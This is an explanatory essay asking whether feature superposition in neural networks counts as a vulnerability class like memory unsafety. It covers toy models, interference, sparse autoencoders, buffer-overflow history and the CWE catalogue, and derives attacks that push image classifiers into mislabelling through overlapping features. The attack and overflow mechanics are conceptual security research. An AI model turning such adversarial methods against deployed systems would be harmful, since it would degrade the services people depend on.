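# Feature superposition as a possible vulnerability class, compared with memory unsafety

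## Feature superposition, adversarial examples and memory unsafety

Feature superposition occurs when an artificial neural network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions, so the internal representations of different properties overlap. Interpretability researchers began studying it because it makes networks hard to interpret. It may also matter for security, because when two properties overlap, changing one also changes the value the network computes for the other, which an attacker might exploit.

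Memory unsafety is a much older problem in computer security that broadly resembles superposition. A C program stores many pieces of data side by side in memory, and an input too long for its allotted space can overwrite the data next to it. Security engineers treat this as a class of vulnerability, with catalogue entries, detection tools and known fixes. It isn't obvious that superposition should be treated the same way, and testing the comparison requires some terms from both fields.

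### Features as directions

A layer of $m$ neurons turns each input into $m$ numbers, its activations, which one can treat as the coordinates of a point in an $m$-dimensional space. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents: "is in French", say, or "contains a floppy ear". The usual model gives each feature a direction in this activation space. If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$ and is present with strength $a_i$, the activation vector is roughly the sum

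$$h \approx \sum_i a_i v_i .$$

This is the linear representation hypothesis, and it has decent support. In word embeddings (vectors that represent words), subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites this old result as motivation. The hypothesis doesn't cover everything, though. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that represent the days of the week on a circle, which takes up two dimensions rather than a single direction. There is also no fully satisfactory definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three and used the last, which defines a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They concede that this definition is slightly circular.

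A later layer can read a feature by taking the dot product of $h$ with that feature's direction. If all the directions are orthogonal (at right angles), their dot products with one another are zero, and each feature can be read without interference from the others. But a space of $m$ dimensions holds at most $m$ mutually orthogonal directions, so with more than $m$ features, some directions must have nonzero dot products with each other.

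The number of *nearly* orthogonal directions in an $m$-dimensional space grows exponentially with $m$, so a network can represent far more than $m$ features if their directions can overlap slightly. Some overlap is unavoidable. For $d$ unit vectors in $m < d$ dimensions, the sum of the squared overlaps over all ordered pairs of distinct vectors is at least $d(d-m)/m$.

Ordinary networks routinely have more features than dimensions. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) give two examples. ResNet-18, an image classifier, picks among 1,000 classes from a 512-dimensional representation, and the language model Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 possible tokens (words or pieces of words) from 4,096 dimensions. These counts come from the output layer, where the classes or tokens are the features. Nobody knows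 the true number of features in the middle layers.

### The toy model and its readout

Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to show when overlap pays. Its input is a list of $n$ synthetic features. Each is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list through a layer of only $m$ dimensions and then tries to restore it:

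$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b).$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ holds each feature's bias, a learned constant. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, weighted by each feature's importance.

How many of five features the network can represent in two dimensions depends on how sparse they are. When the features are nearly always present, the network represents the two most important ones on separate axes and drops the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, it keeps four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it keeps all five, arranged in a pentagon. Without the ReLU, it would keep no more than two at any sparsity.

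Shi and colleagues use an even smaller example to show why sharing a dimension can be worthwhile. Two on/off features are stored in opposite directions along one dimension, so that $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive $h$ means the first feature is on, and a negative $h$ means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are on, because they cancel and the decoder reads both as off. If each feature is on independently with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^2$ and causes two errors, so the expected number of errors is $2p^2$. Storing only one feature and always guessing "off" for the other gives $p$ expected errors. Sharing therefore produces fewer errors on average whenever $0 < p < 1/2$, and far fewer when the features are rare.

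*Interference* is the price. Assume directions of unit length, and take the dot product of the activation vector with the direction of feature $j$:

$$v_j^{\top}h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j^{\top}v_i).$$

The first term is feature $j$'s own activation. The rest is interference from the other active features, each of which contributes its activation multiplied by its overlap with $j$.

In the pentagon, for example, each direction has a dot product of about 0.31 with its two neighbours and about −0.81 with the two far directions. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, its own readout is 1, its neighbours' readouts are 0.31 and the far pair's are −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative values. A bias of −0.31 removes the false readings at the neighbours but also reduces the true reading to 0.69, and the trained networks lengthen their directions a little to compensate. The decoder then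 correctly outputs a nonzero value only for feature 1.

When both neighbours of feature 1 are on and feature 1 is off, their two directions add up to a vector of length 0.62 pointing exactly along feature 1. After the bias, the decoder outputs 0.31 for feature 1 and zero for every other feature. It therefore misses both features that were present and wrongly detects feature 1.

This kind of accident is rare on ordinary inputs because the features are sparse. If each of the five features is independently active on 10 percent of inputs, two or more are active together on about 8 percent of inputs. If each is active on 1 percent, that falls to about one input in a thousand. In larger networks, if at most $k$ features are active, each with strength at most 1, and no two directions overlap by more than $\mu$, the interference at any readout cannot exceed $k\mu$. Sparsity keeps $k$ low, and contributions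 of opposite sign often cancel.

None of that holds when an attacker chooses the input. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, observe that a negative bias works only while the total interference stays bounded, and that an adversary can coordinate many small activations so that their contributions add up instead of cancelling. They note the same gap in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse signal from few measurements. Its guarantees hold with high probability under random conditions, but an attacker's input is not random.

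### Superposition, polysemantic neurons and sparse autoencoders

In superposition, a representation has more features than dimensions, so some feature directions overlap, but a decoder can still approximately recover each feature. The degree of superposition is measured in *features per dimension*, the number of represented features divided by the number of dimensions, $m$. A value above 1 means superposition. In the toy model, this is the sum of the squared lengths of the feature directions divided by $m$, since a stored feature has a direction of length about 1 and a dropped feature has length about 0. Shi and colleagues measure the decoder's error as an average over the ordinary distribution of inputs, so a representation can have a low error and still fail badly on inputs which that distribution almost never produces.

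People often confuse superposition with *polysemanticity*, in which a neuron responds to several unrelated features. Superposition produces polysemantic neurons because there are more features than neurons, but Shi and colleagues give an example in which they appear without it. Two features are represented in two dimensions, one along each neuron's axis, so each neuron responds to one feature. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features and looks polysemantic. The directions are still at right angles, though, so rotating them back restores one feature per neuron.

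In the rotated case, an attacker who changes the first feature does not change the readout of the second, so there is no interference to exploit, even if individual neurons respond to both features. Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence that a model has interference between features.

In a trained network the feature directions are unknown, so researchers have to estimate them, usually with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). This is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes a long list of coefficients, most of them zero, and its decoder multiplies each coefficient by its dictionary direction and adds the results. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises or caps the number of nonzero coefficients. If this works, the dictionary directions approximate the network's feature directions.

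SAEs often recover a model's features only partially. An SAE may split one feature into several dictionary entries, or find different entries when trained again from another random start. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs that scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, so that size is not a count of the model's features. One dictionary for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million entries, of which only about 12 million were ever active. Nearly all claims about how much superposition a real model contains rest on such proxies, so they deserve less confidence than the same claims about toy models.

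### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. A typical case is a photograph with faint noise added, which a person still labels correctly but a classifier mislabels. Formally, one chooses a budget $\varepsilon$ and a way to measure the size of a change, then checks whether the model errs on any input within $\varepsilon$ of the original. The budget limits the change to each pixel under the $\ell_\infty$ measure, and the overall length of the change under $\ell_2$. An attack is untargeted if any wrong answer counts as success, and targeted if the model must give the answer the attacker picked.

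*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) is a standard way to search for such inputs. At each step the attacker computes how the model's error would respond to a small change in every input coordinate, and moves the input in the direction that raises the error fastest. If the result has left the permitted range, the attacker moves it back to the nearest permitted point. For the $\ell_\infty$ case, one step is

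$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^{(t)}, y)\right)\right),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on the correct label $y$, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ does the moving back. Stevinson and colleagues run 50 such steps from each of five starting points. PGD needs the model's gradients, and so in practice its weights, but attacks computed on one model often work on another.

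This definition refers only to inputs and outputs, not to features, so many mechanisms could produce an adversarial example. Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition as one such mechanism after finding that, as superposition formed, their toy model became more than three times as vulnerable. They were reluctant to guess how much of the problem it explains in practice.

### Memory unsafety, weaknesses and vulnerabilities

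A program is memory-unsafe if it can read or write memory it has no right to. The best-known case is the buffer overflow. A buffer is a stretch of memory set aside for one piece of data. The *Secure by Design Alert* from the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, describes an overflow as an attacker reading or writing outside the buffer. Languages such as C make this easy. They let programmers manipulate memory directly, so a routine-looking operation can corrupt it, as DARPA's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities Once and for All* (2024) explains.

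Memory-safety flaws can do much more than produce a wrong result. According to NSA's *Software Memory Safety* (2023), an attacker may be able to crash the program at will, or change its instructions while it runs so that it does something else entirely. *It Is Time to Standardize Principles and Practices for Software Memory Safety* attributes about two-thirds of critical vulnerabilities in every major software platform to these flaws for more than two decades. One bad line among millions can be enough to give an attacker total control. The paper also criticizes the field's continued lack of shared, technology-neutral terminology for stating what memory safety requires, which is a reason for caution about holding neural networks to a stricter standard.

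Security engineers distinguish between weaknesses, vulnerabilities and exploits. A *weakness* is a type of flaw that can recur in many products. The *CWE Glossary* from MITRE, the non-profit that runs the main catalogue of weaknesses, defines it loosely as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. A *vulnerability* is an actual flaw in a component. It results from a weakness, and someone can exploit it to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. CSTA's *Exploit*, a glossary entry for computer science teachers, defines an *exploit* as the software, data or sequence of commands that takes advantage of a vulnerability.

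Two separate lists follow this division. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) names types of weakness, such as "Out-of-bounds Write" (CWE-787). OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list assigns numbers to publicly known vulnerabilities in specific products.

In neural networks, superposition would be the weakness, the particular overlaps in one trained model the vulnerability, and an adversarial input that works through them the exploit. The argument for this comparison is that in both memory unsafety and superposition, things that should be separate share a space and nothing checks the boundary. A C program does not, by itself, stop a write to one buffer from landing in the next, and a network's readout does not establish which feature a signal came from. The ReLU and the bias filter only by size, so in the pentagon example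 a false reading of 0.31 at feature 1 passes just as a true one would.

The analogy is weak in at least one respect. MITRE treats a weakness that allows a buffer overflow as incorrect in every context. Interference between features comes in degrees, and some remains after training because the extra features reduce the model's error by more than the interference increases it.

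## How the buffer overflow became a catalogued weakness

Security researchers had described the buffer overflow by 1972, but the catalogue that now lists it as a type of weakness dates from 2006. In between, people had to discover that the same mistake occurred in many programs and gave an attacker much the same power in each, because of how running programs use memory.

### A stack overflow, step by step

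When a C program calls a function, the processor stores the *return address*, the location where the program will resume once the function finishes. This address goes on the stack, a region of memory that also holds the function's local variables, so data from a user can lie a few bytes away from data that determines what the program does next.

In *Smashing The Stack For Fun And Profit*, Aleph One demonstrates the problem with a function that copies a string into a 16-byte buffer. The copying routine continues until it reaches the zero byte that marks the end of the string, without checking whether the string fits in the buffer. Aleph One passes it a string of 255 As. The first 16 fill the buffer, and the rest overwrite the memory after it, including the return address. When the function finishes, the processor jumps to the address encoded by four As. That address lies outside the program's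 memory, so the program crashes.

An attacker who chooses those four bytes can decide where the program goes next. In the attack Aleph One goes on to describe, the oversized input also contains machine instructions, and the new return address points to them. The program runs the attacker's instructions with its own privileges. *Buffer Overflows*, by Cowan, Wagle and colleagues, describes the usual aim as taking control of a privileged program and, through it, the whole machine.

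None of this depends on what the program is for. Aleph One's list of recently affected software includes a logging service (syslog), a mail server (sendmail), a job scheduler (at), a tool for attaching disks (mount) and a library for building graphical interfaces (Xt). These do very different jobs, but C compilers lay out the stack in much the same way for all of them. Someone who had learned to attack the mail server this way could use the same technique on the scheduler with a different input. By contrast, a mistake in the mail server's forwarding rules would give an attacker some power over mail but would not help them attack the scheduler.

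An overflow can be useful to an attacker without reaching the return address. MITRE's catalogue entry for the whole family, *Improper Restriction of Operations within the Bounds of a Memory Buffer*, notes that changing a single byte can be enough, for instance if that byte records whether the user is an administrator. Reading past the end of a buffer can also expose secrets or reveal the buffer's location in memory, which helps with further attacks.

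### From a description to a category

The 1972 description is in James P. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Buffer Overflows and History* (2008) quotes the passage. It describes operating-system code that "does not check the source and destination addresses properly", which lets a user overwrite parts of the monitor (the supervising part of the system), inject code and seize control of the machine. The passage gives both the cause and the consequence of the flaw, but it doesn't show how many other programs had it.

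In November 1988, the Morris worm showed that a buffer overflow could be exploited in practice, and by an attacker who wasn't logged in to the target machine. The worm copied itself across the early internet, partly by attacking fingerd, a Unix service that answered queries about users. Fingerd read each query with the C function gets, which copies input into a buffer without checking its size, and the worm sent a query too long for the buffer.

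According to *A Comparative Analysis of Methods of Defense against Buffer Overflow Attacks*, the number of overflow attacks stayed relatively low from 1988 to 1996. Engineers fixed the cases they knew about, and few people found new ones because the method was obscure and had a reputation for being difficult.

An article by Aleph One, the handle of Elias Levy, provided a general method in the hacker magazine Phrack in 1996. It gave readers reason to think that many programs contained overflows, and techniques that would probably work on a suspect program even without its source code. The article probably sped up a search that had already begun, since Levy wrote in the introduction that discoveries and attacks had risen sharply over the previous few months. The *Comparative Analysis* therefore probably overstates the article's role when it credits it with setting off the wave of discoveries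 that followed. The article may also have helped defenders, as Shostack + Friends Blog credits this more open discussion with getting protections built into compilers and operating systems. Even so, the first six advisories of 2002 from CERT, the response centre set up after the Morris worm, all concerned buffer overflows.

Two MITRE employees, David Mann and Steven Christey, proposed a common list of names for vulnerabilities at a workshop at Purdue University in January 1999. This became the CVE list, which opened to the public that September with 321 entries, according to CVE's *History*. With one identifier per vulnerability, researchers could check whether they were talking about the same flaw, and anyone could count the known flaws.

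But a list of individual vulnerabilities doesn't show which of them are alike. The CVE team had sorted its entries into rough groups, but MITRE's *History* describes these as too coarse for companies that sold tools for finding flaws in code. So in 2005 MITRE sorted more than 1,500 real vulnerabilities from the list into 290 types of flaw. The resulting working document, called PLOVER, became the basis of the CWE catalogue. The same history dates the catalogue's first release to 2006, while MITRE's *Process Approach* puts a version 0.1 in 2005. The programme celebrated its twentieth anniversary in September 2026.

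The category thus came last, after a description, an incident, a general method and a count, and the people who defined it generalized from real cases. Research on superposition has gone in nearly the opposite order. Researchers began with a mechanism they could study in very small networks, and only then asked how many failures of ordinary models it explains.

### How CWE arranges memory errors

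Version 5.0 of CWE, released on 28 October 2026, contains 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Counting the views and groupings that help people navigate them, it has 1,477 entries. The main hierarchy, MITRE's *Complete Weakness Hierarchy*, sorts weaknesses chiefly by the faulty behaviour involved rather than by how engineers detect or fix them.

Each weakness also has one of four levels of abstraction, which MITRE defines in its glossary. A *pillar* is the most abstract. "Incorrect Calculation", for example, does not specify where the mistake occurs or what it affects. A *class* is narrower but still usually independent of any language or technology. A *base* weakness has enough detail for a reader to infer specific methods of detection and prevention. A *variant* is tied to a particular kind of product, language or technology.

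CWE-119, the class entry for the whole family, covers any read or write outside a buffer's intended boundary. The main hierarchy has ten more specific weaknesses directly under it, including out-of-bounds write (CWE-787), out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) and the use of a pointer to memory that the program has already released (CWE-825). The copy without a size check that Aleph One demonstrated has its own base entry, CWE-120, the "classic buffer overflow". The main hierarchy places CWE-120 under out-of-bounds write, while a simplified view places it directly under CWE-119. Variant entries cover overflows on the stack (CWE-121) and on the heap (CWE-122), which is the memory that a program requests as it runs.

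Even this family has no agreed boundary. In the CWE-119 entry, MITRE notes that "memory safety" is not a formal term and that practitioners probably disagree about which weaknesses it covers. Some people use "buffer overflow" only for writing past the end of a buffer, while others use it for any access beyond either end. So a proposed class for superposition would not have to settle every borderline case, as long as its central cases were clear.

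MITRE discourages people from filing vulnerabilities under CWE-119 because the entry is too general to identify the mistake. A developer who learns that a program "accessed memory out of bounds" still has to work out how, while "copied the input without checking its size" points to the line that needs changing. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) recommends using a more specific base or variant entry whenever an accurate one exists.

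The latest ranking, MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), shows the effect. It draws on 39,080 vulnerabilities published between June 2024 and June 2025, and scores each weakness by how many of them it caused and their average severity. CWE-119 dropped off the list, but six narrower memory errors are on it. The last column of the table gives the number of vulnerabilities under each entry that attackers are known to have exploited, according to CISA's catalogue.

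| Weakness | 2025 rank | 2024 rank | Known exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| Use after free (CWE-416) | 7 | 8 | 14 |
| Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Classic buffer overflow (CWE-120) | 11 | not ranked | 0 |
| Stack-based buffer overflow (CWE-121) | 14 | not ranked | 4 |
| Heap-based buffer overflow (CWE-122) | 16 | not ranked | 6 |

The three unranked entries are old problems. For earlier lists, MITRE converted every vulnerability to a simplified set of 130 weaknesses before counting, which hid many of the specific ones. It stopped doing this in 2025. The fall of out-of-bounds write from second to fifth may be partly due to this change, so it is poor evidence that memory errors are becoming rarer.

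The six entries account for 39 of the 123 known exploited vulnerabilities listed across the Top 25, although a vulnerability filed under two weaknesses would count twice. Some definitions would count null pointer dereference, in 13th place, as a seventh memory error. CWE-120 can rank in the Top 25 with no known exploited vulnerabilities because the ranking measures how common and severe reported flaws are, rather than how often attackers use them.

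### Five tests for a vulnerability class

CWE has no published checklist for deciding whether something counts as a class of vulnerability. The five tests below are based on CWE's definitions and its rules for proposing a new entry, the *Guidelines for Content Submissions*. They were written for the comparison with superposition, and MITRE does not use them in this form. "Class" has its ordinary meaning here and could cover a CWE entry at any of the four levels.

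1. The flaw breaks a rule that someone can state.
2. One cause recurs across different products.
3. The flaw is useful to an attacker.
4. Investigators can trace particular failures back to it.
5. Engineers know ways to detect or prevent it.

A stated rule is needed because the guidelines require the summary of a new entry to describe what the code was meant to do and what the mistake was. They warn submitters against defining a weakness by the attack, its impact or the absence of some protection. "An attacker can make the classifier mislabel a photograph" would therefore not qualify as a weakness, because it describes only an attack and its result.

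For a buffer overflow the rule fits on one line. If a buffer holds $n$ bytes, numbered from 0, a program that uses it to read or write byte $i$ must have

$$0 \le i < n .$$

Anyone can apply this without knowing what the program is for, which isn't true of every security flaw. MITRE's glossary describes flaws in "business logic", where one needs to know an organisation's own rules to tell a mistake from legitimate behaviour. MITRE adds that automatic analysis may miss these flaws because the operations themselves run without error.

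Interference comes in degrees, but that alone would not keep superposition out of the catalogue. The glossary uses "insufficient" only for security properties that vary on a sliding scale. Its example is randomness, since a cryptographic key needs much better random numbers than the choice of a greeting message does. A rule about interference could similarly set a limit that depends on what the model is used for, though someone would still have to define that limit.

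Recurrence matters because a weakness is a type of flaw, and a single case cannot establish a type. Under the guidelines, submitters should identify, where known, several publicly reported vulnerabilities in real software. GCVE's *Buffer Copy without Checking Size of Input ('Classic Buffer Overflow')*, a vulnerability database's copy of the CWE-120 entry, lists five from 1999 to 2003. The attacker supplied a long command argument in one, a long environment variable (a setting that a program inherits when it starts) in another, and an extremely long web cookie in two more.

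A program can go out of bounds for many reasons, and MITRE lists twelve other weaknesses that can lead to CWE-119. In one common sequence, the original mistake is in the arithmetic. A program calculates how much memory it needs, but the result is too big for the variable that holds it and wraps round to a small number. The program then copies the full data into a buffer that is far too small. All these cases end with an access to memory that no check kept within bounds. A class can therefore have many earlier causes, provided that the immediate cause is always the same.

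On the attacker's side, the guidelines call for identifying which security property an exploit would violate, such as confidentiality, integrity or availability. Memory errors can violate all three, but not every overflow is useful to an attacker. According to the GCVE copy of the entry, an analysis tool may report an overflow that a user can trigger only from the command line, in a program with no special privileges. Users who attacked such a program on their own machine would mostly gain powers they already had. The same flaw would be critical in a mail server. Whether an overflow is worth exploiting depends on who controls the input and what the program is allowed to do, and the same questions apply to a neural network.

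Traceability comes from the links between CWE and CVE. Each weakness is supposed to have a list of actual vulnerabilities, which MITRE regards as partial validation of the weakness. To link the two, someone has to examine a particular failure and identify the mistake behind it. According to MITRE, the organisations that publish CVE records made this link for 67 percent of the records in the 2025 dataset, up from 53 percent a year earlier.

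The evidence for an overflow can be very direct. The letter A has the code 41 in hexadecimal, so Aleph One's program crashes while trying to continue from address `0x41414141`. That address shows that the input has replaced the return address. An engineer can add the missing size check and run the same input again. If the crash disappears and nothing else about the program has changed, other explanations are unlikely. Tools such as AddressSanitizer make overflows easier to detect by adding checks during compilation and reporting a bad access when it happens, but the engineer still has to find the mistake that led to it.

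By definition, a base weakness must be specific enough to suggest how to detect and prevent it. Under the guidelines, entries should also include mitigations, with ratings of how well each one works, and avoid vague advice such as "validate inputs". Buffer overflows meet these criteria well. The CWE-120 entry rates automated analysis of source code as highly effective, and describes detection techniques for buffer errors as more mature than those for most other weaknesses. Some languages prevent nearly all such errors. Remedies within C are weaker. Replacing an unlimited copy with one that takes a maximum length gets only a "moderate" rating, because the programmer can still miscalculate the length.

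The five tests shouldn't carry equal weight. The code in Anderson's study was already flawed in 1972, decades before anyone had a catalogue of similar cases or mature tools for finding them. According to CWE, newly discovered weaknesses can take longer to enter the catalogue because they may need original research first. If superposition fell short on recurrence or detection, that might only mean the research is young. It would be more serious if nobody could state a rule, because then nobody could say what mistake the network had made.

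## How an attacker can use overlapping features

Superposition lets an attacker make a network detect a feature that is absent from the input by changing other features whose directions overlap with it. Like a buffer overflow, this attack reaches its target indirectly.

### How small overlaps add up

Elhage and colleagues illustrate the weakness with the row of weights that connects every input feature to the first feature's readout in their toy model. If no directions overlap, the row is a 1 followed by zeros. In superposition, small positive and negative numbers replace the zeros, and each gives an attacker a little influence over the first feature.

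The attack that Gorton and Lewis describe combines many of these small influences:

1. The attacker chooses a target feature and identifies the features that overlap with it.
2. They change each of those features slightly, raising it if its overlap with the target is positive and lowering it if the overlap is negative. Every change then pushes the target's readout upwards.
3. The contributions add up until they exceed the negative bias that normally suppresses interference, and the ReLU lets the remainder through.
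4. The next layer receives a positive value for the target feature and computes with it as if the feature were present.

Suppose 400 features each have an overlap of 0.05 or −0.05 with the target, and the attacker changes each of them by 0.05, choosing the sign that raises the target's readout. Each change raises the readout by only 0.0025, but all 400 together raise it by 1, as much as the target feature itself would at full strength. If the signs were random, most of the changes would cancel and the total would typically be about 0.05. A bias of −0.2 would remove that smaller total completely, but would reduce the attacker's total by only a fifth.

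Gorton and Lewis write that an attacker can make the total arbitrarily large, subject to the perturbation budget. That limit matters a lot. In this example, the 400 small changes form a perturbation of length 1, the same length as the change needed to switch the target feature on directly. The attacker therefore doesn't get by with a smaller perturbation, but does cause a false reading of the target feature without changing that feature directly.

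### Five directions in a plane

The pentagon from the toy model is small enough to work out exactly what overlap is worth to an attacker. Five unit directions lie 72 degrees apart in a plane, and feature 1's overlaps with features 1 to 5 are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. If the attacker changes the five features by $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_5$, the linear readout of feature 1 changes by

$$\delta_1 + 0.309\,\delta_2 - 0.809\,\delta_3 - 0.809\,\delta_4 + 0.309\,\delta_5 .$$

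Let the perturbation have length $\varepsilon$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is largest when the changes are proportional to the overlaps, and its maximum is $\varepsilon$ times the length of the row of overlaps:

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{1 + 2(0.309)^2 + 2(0.809)^2} = \varepsilon\sqrt{2.5} \approx 1.58\,\varepsilon .$$

If the features were orthogonal, the row would be a 1 followed by zeros, and the maximum would be $\varepsilon$. The table gives the corresponding figures for attackers with less freedom.

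| What the attacker may do | Largest change in feature 1's readout | With orthogonal features |
|---|---|---|
| Change all five features | 1.58ε | ε |
| Change any feature except feature 1 | 1.22ε | 0 |
| Only raise features 2 to 5, to increase the readout | 0.44ε | 0 |
| Only raise features 2 to 5, to decrease the readout | 1.14ε | 0 |

The second row is the closest to an overflow, because neither feature 1 nor its correct readout has changed. The last two rows apply when features 2 to 5 start at zero and cannot be negative, as in the toy model. The attacker can then increase the readout only through the two neighbours, whose overlaps are small, but can decrease it through the two far features, whose overlaps are large.

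These figures leave out the ReLU and the bias. With a bias of −0.31 and an empty input, the attacker has to raise features 2 and 5 by slightly more than 0.5 each, a perturbation of length 0.71, before the decoder outputs anything for feature 1. Such thresholds hindered Elhage and colleagues when they searched for attacks by gradient descent. In very sparse models the ReLUs output zero about 99 percent of the time, so the gradient gave almost no guidance. They instead calculated the best attack on each feature from its row of overlaps and used the most damaging one.

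Hiding a feature is easier in this arrangement. If feature 1 is active at strength 1, raising features 3 and 4 by 0.43 each (a perturbation of length 0.60) reduces feature 1's output to zero. The decoder then outputs zero for all five features, although three are active. Training may favour arrangements with this weakness. Elhage and colleagues point out that negative interference causes no error when only one feature is active, because the ReLU removes it. Their toy models therefore tend to learn negative overlaps rather than positive ones, and an attacker needs negative overlaps to hide a feature by raising others.

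### The gain in general

The same calculation works for any number of features. Let $V$ be the matrix whose columns are $d$ unit directions $v_1, \dots, v_d$ in $m$ dimensions. A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can change the linear readout of feature $j$ by at most $\varepsilon$ times the length of $V^{\top}v_j$, and the square of that length is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} (v_j^{\top}v_i)^2 = v_j^{\top}VV^{\top}v_j .$$

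Directions are evenly spread, in the relevant sense, if their squared overlaps with a unit vector add up to the same number wherever that vector points. As Shi and colleagues put it, they form a unit-norm tight frame, and $VV^{\top} = (d/m)I$. The factor has to be $d/m$ because the $d$ unit vectors have a total squared length of $d$, which they share equally among $m$ dimensions. The attacker's gain is therefore

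$$\sqrt{d/m},$$

the square root of features per dimension. For the pentagon this is $\sqrt{5/2}$, or 1.58.

Evenly spread directions are the best case for the defender. The earlier lower bound on total squared overlap implies that the average squared gain over all features is at least $d/m$ for any arrangement of unit directions. If some features have a gain below $\sqrt{d/m}$, others must have a gain above it.

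If the attacker does not change the target feature, the gain is $\sqrt{d/m - 1}$, which reaches 1 at two features per dimension. At or above that ratio, a perturbation of the other features can move the target's readout as far as an equally long change to the target itself. This matches a threshold in Elhage and colleagues' work, where if a feature's squared overlaps with the others sum to 1 or more, they can drive it as strongly as it can drive itself.

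If feature directions are evenly spread and of unit length, the gain is the square root of the number of features per dimension, so it grows slowly. On that assumption, it would be about 5.6 for the output layer of Llama 3 8B, which has about 31 tokens per dimension, and 1.4 for ResNet-18. The attacker does better under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, which limits each change separately, because they can change every feature by the full $\varepsilon$. In the pentagon, this moves the readout by 3.24ε.

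### How errors spread to later layers

Gorton and Lewis argue that the vulnerability compounds with depth, because features that an attack wrongly activates in one layer are inputs to the next, where they can act as another set of small, coordinated changes. They don't calculate this effect, but research on how networks compute in superposition offers a way to check it.

Superposition affects the connections between layers as well as the features within them. Olah, Turner and Conerly describe their 2025 note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, as very preliminary. It explains that if two successive layers both have features in superposition, some of the effective weights between those features are spurious. These interference weights don't improve the network's performance, but signals still pass through them. The note mentions a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial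 examples.

*Circuits in Superposition 2*, a post on the Alignment Forum, estimates how such errors grow. It describes a network that runs many small circuits, each computing one thing, on shared neurons. Signals from the active circuits leak into inactive ones, and in the next layer they leak back into the active circuits as noise. This noise first appears in the second layer and is the largest source of error. Without filtering, each layer would multiply the error by roughly the square root of the number of circuit neurons per network neuron. This is the same kind of factor as the gain in the pentagon. Since it is greater than 1, the errors would soon overwhelm the signal.

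In the post's construction, small disturbances don't spread through inactive circuits. Neurons that serve only those circuits stay at zero and pass nothing on, provided that few circuits are active and the error stays below their tolerance. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion for networks that compute with on/off features. They add error-correcting layers, which keep the computation reliable through many layers as long as few features are active at each one.

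Neither work considers attackers, and both assume that few features are active at once, which an attacker would try to change. A correction layer can restore an on/off feature only while it is closer to the correct value than to the wrong one. A disturbance too small to push the feature past the midpoint between the two may die out within a layer or two, so errors don't always compound. A larger disturbance enters the next layer as an ordinary signal.

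Gorton and Lewis used SAEs to count the active features in ResNet-18 on 100,000 clean images and on attacked versions, and their results fit this picture. PGD raised the average only from 36 to 40 after the first layer, but from 126 to 351 in the last stage. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single gradient step, raised the count more after the first layer, to 46, but barely changed it in the last stage, where it reached 128. A large early disturbance was therefore not enough to cause a large increase in the last stage. The effect grew with depth only for PGD, which repeatedly uses gradients through the whole network. The counts are only indirect evidence of interference, since an SAE may need more dictionary entries to describe any unfamiliar activation vector.

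### The best attack on a classifier

So far the attacker has set the features directly, which is possible only in a toy model. Against a real classifier they can change only the input, such as the pixels of an image, and the network determines which features respond. Stevinson and colleagues work out the best attack for the simplest version of this problem, where everything is linear.

An encoder $E$ maps the input $x$ to an activation vector $h = Ex$. Each class $c$ has a readout direction $w_c$ and a score $z_c = w_c^{\top}h$, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. The attacker wants to move an input from class $j$ to class $k$, so they try to increase $z_k - z_j$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes this difference by

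$$(w_k - w_j)^{\top}E\delta = g^{\top}\delta, \qquad g = E^{\top}(w_k - w_j).$$

By Cauchy–Schwarz again, the change is at most $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert$ for a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$. The attacker achieves this by pointing the perturbation along $g$:

$$\delta^{*} = \varepsilon\,\frac{E^{\top}(w_k - w_j)}{\lVert E^{\top}(w_k - w_j)\rVert}.$$

This is their first proposition. The difference between the two readout directions is the most effective direction in activation space, and $E^{\top}$ maps it to a change in the input. If $g$ is zero, no perturbation changes the difference in scores.

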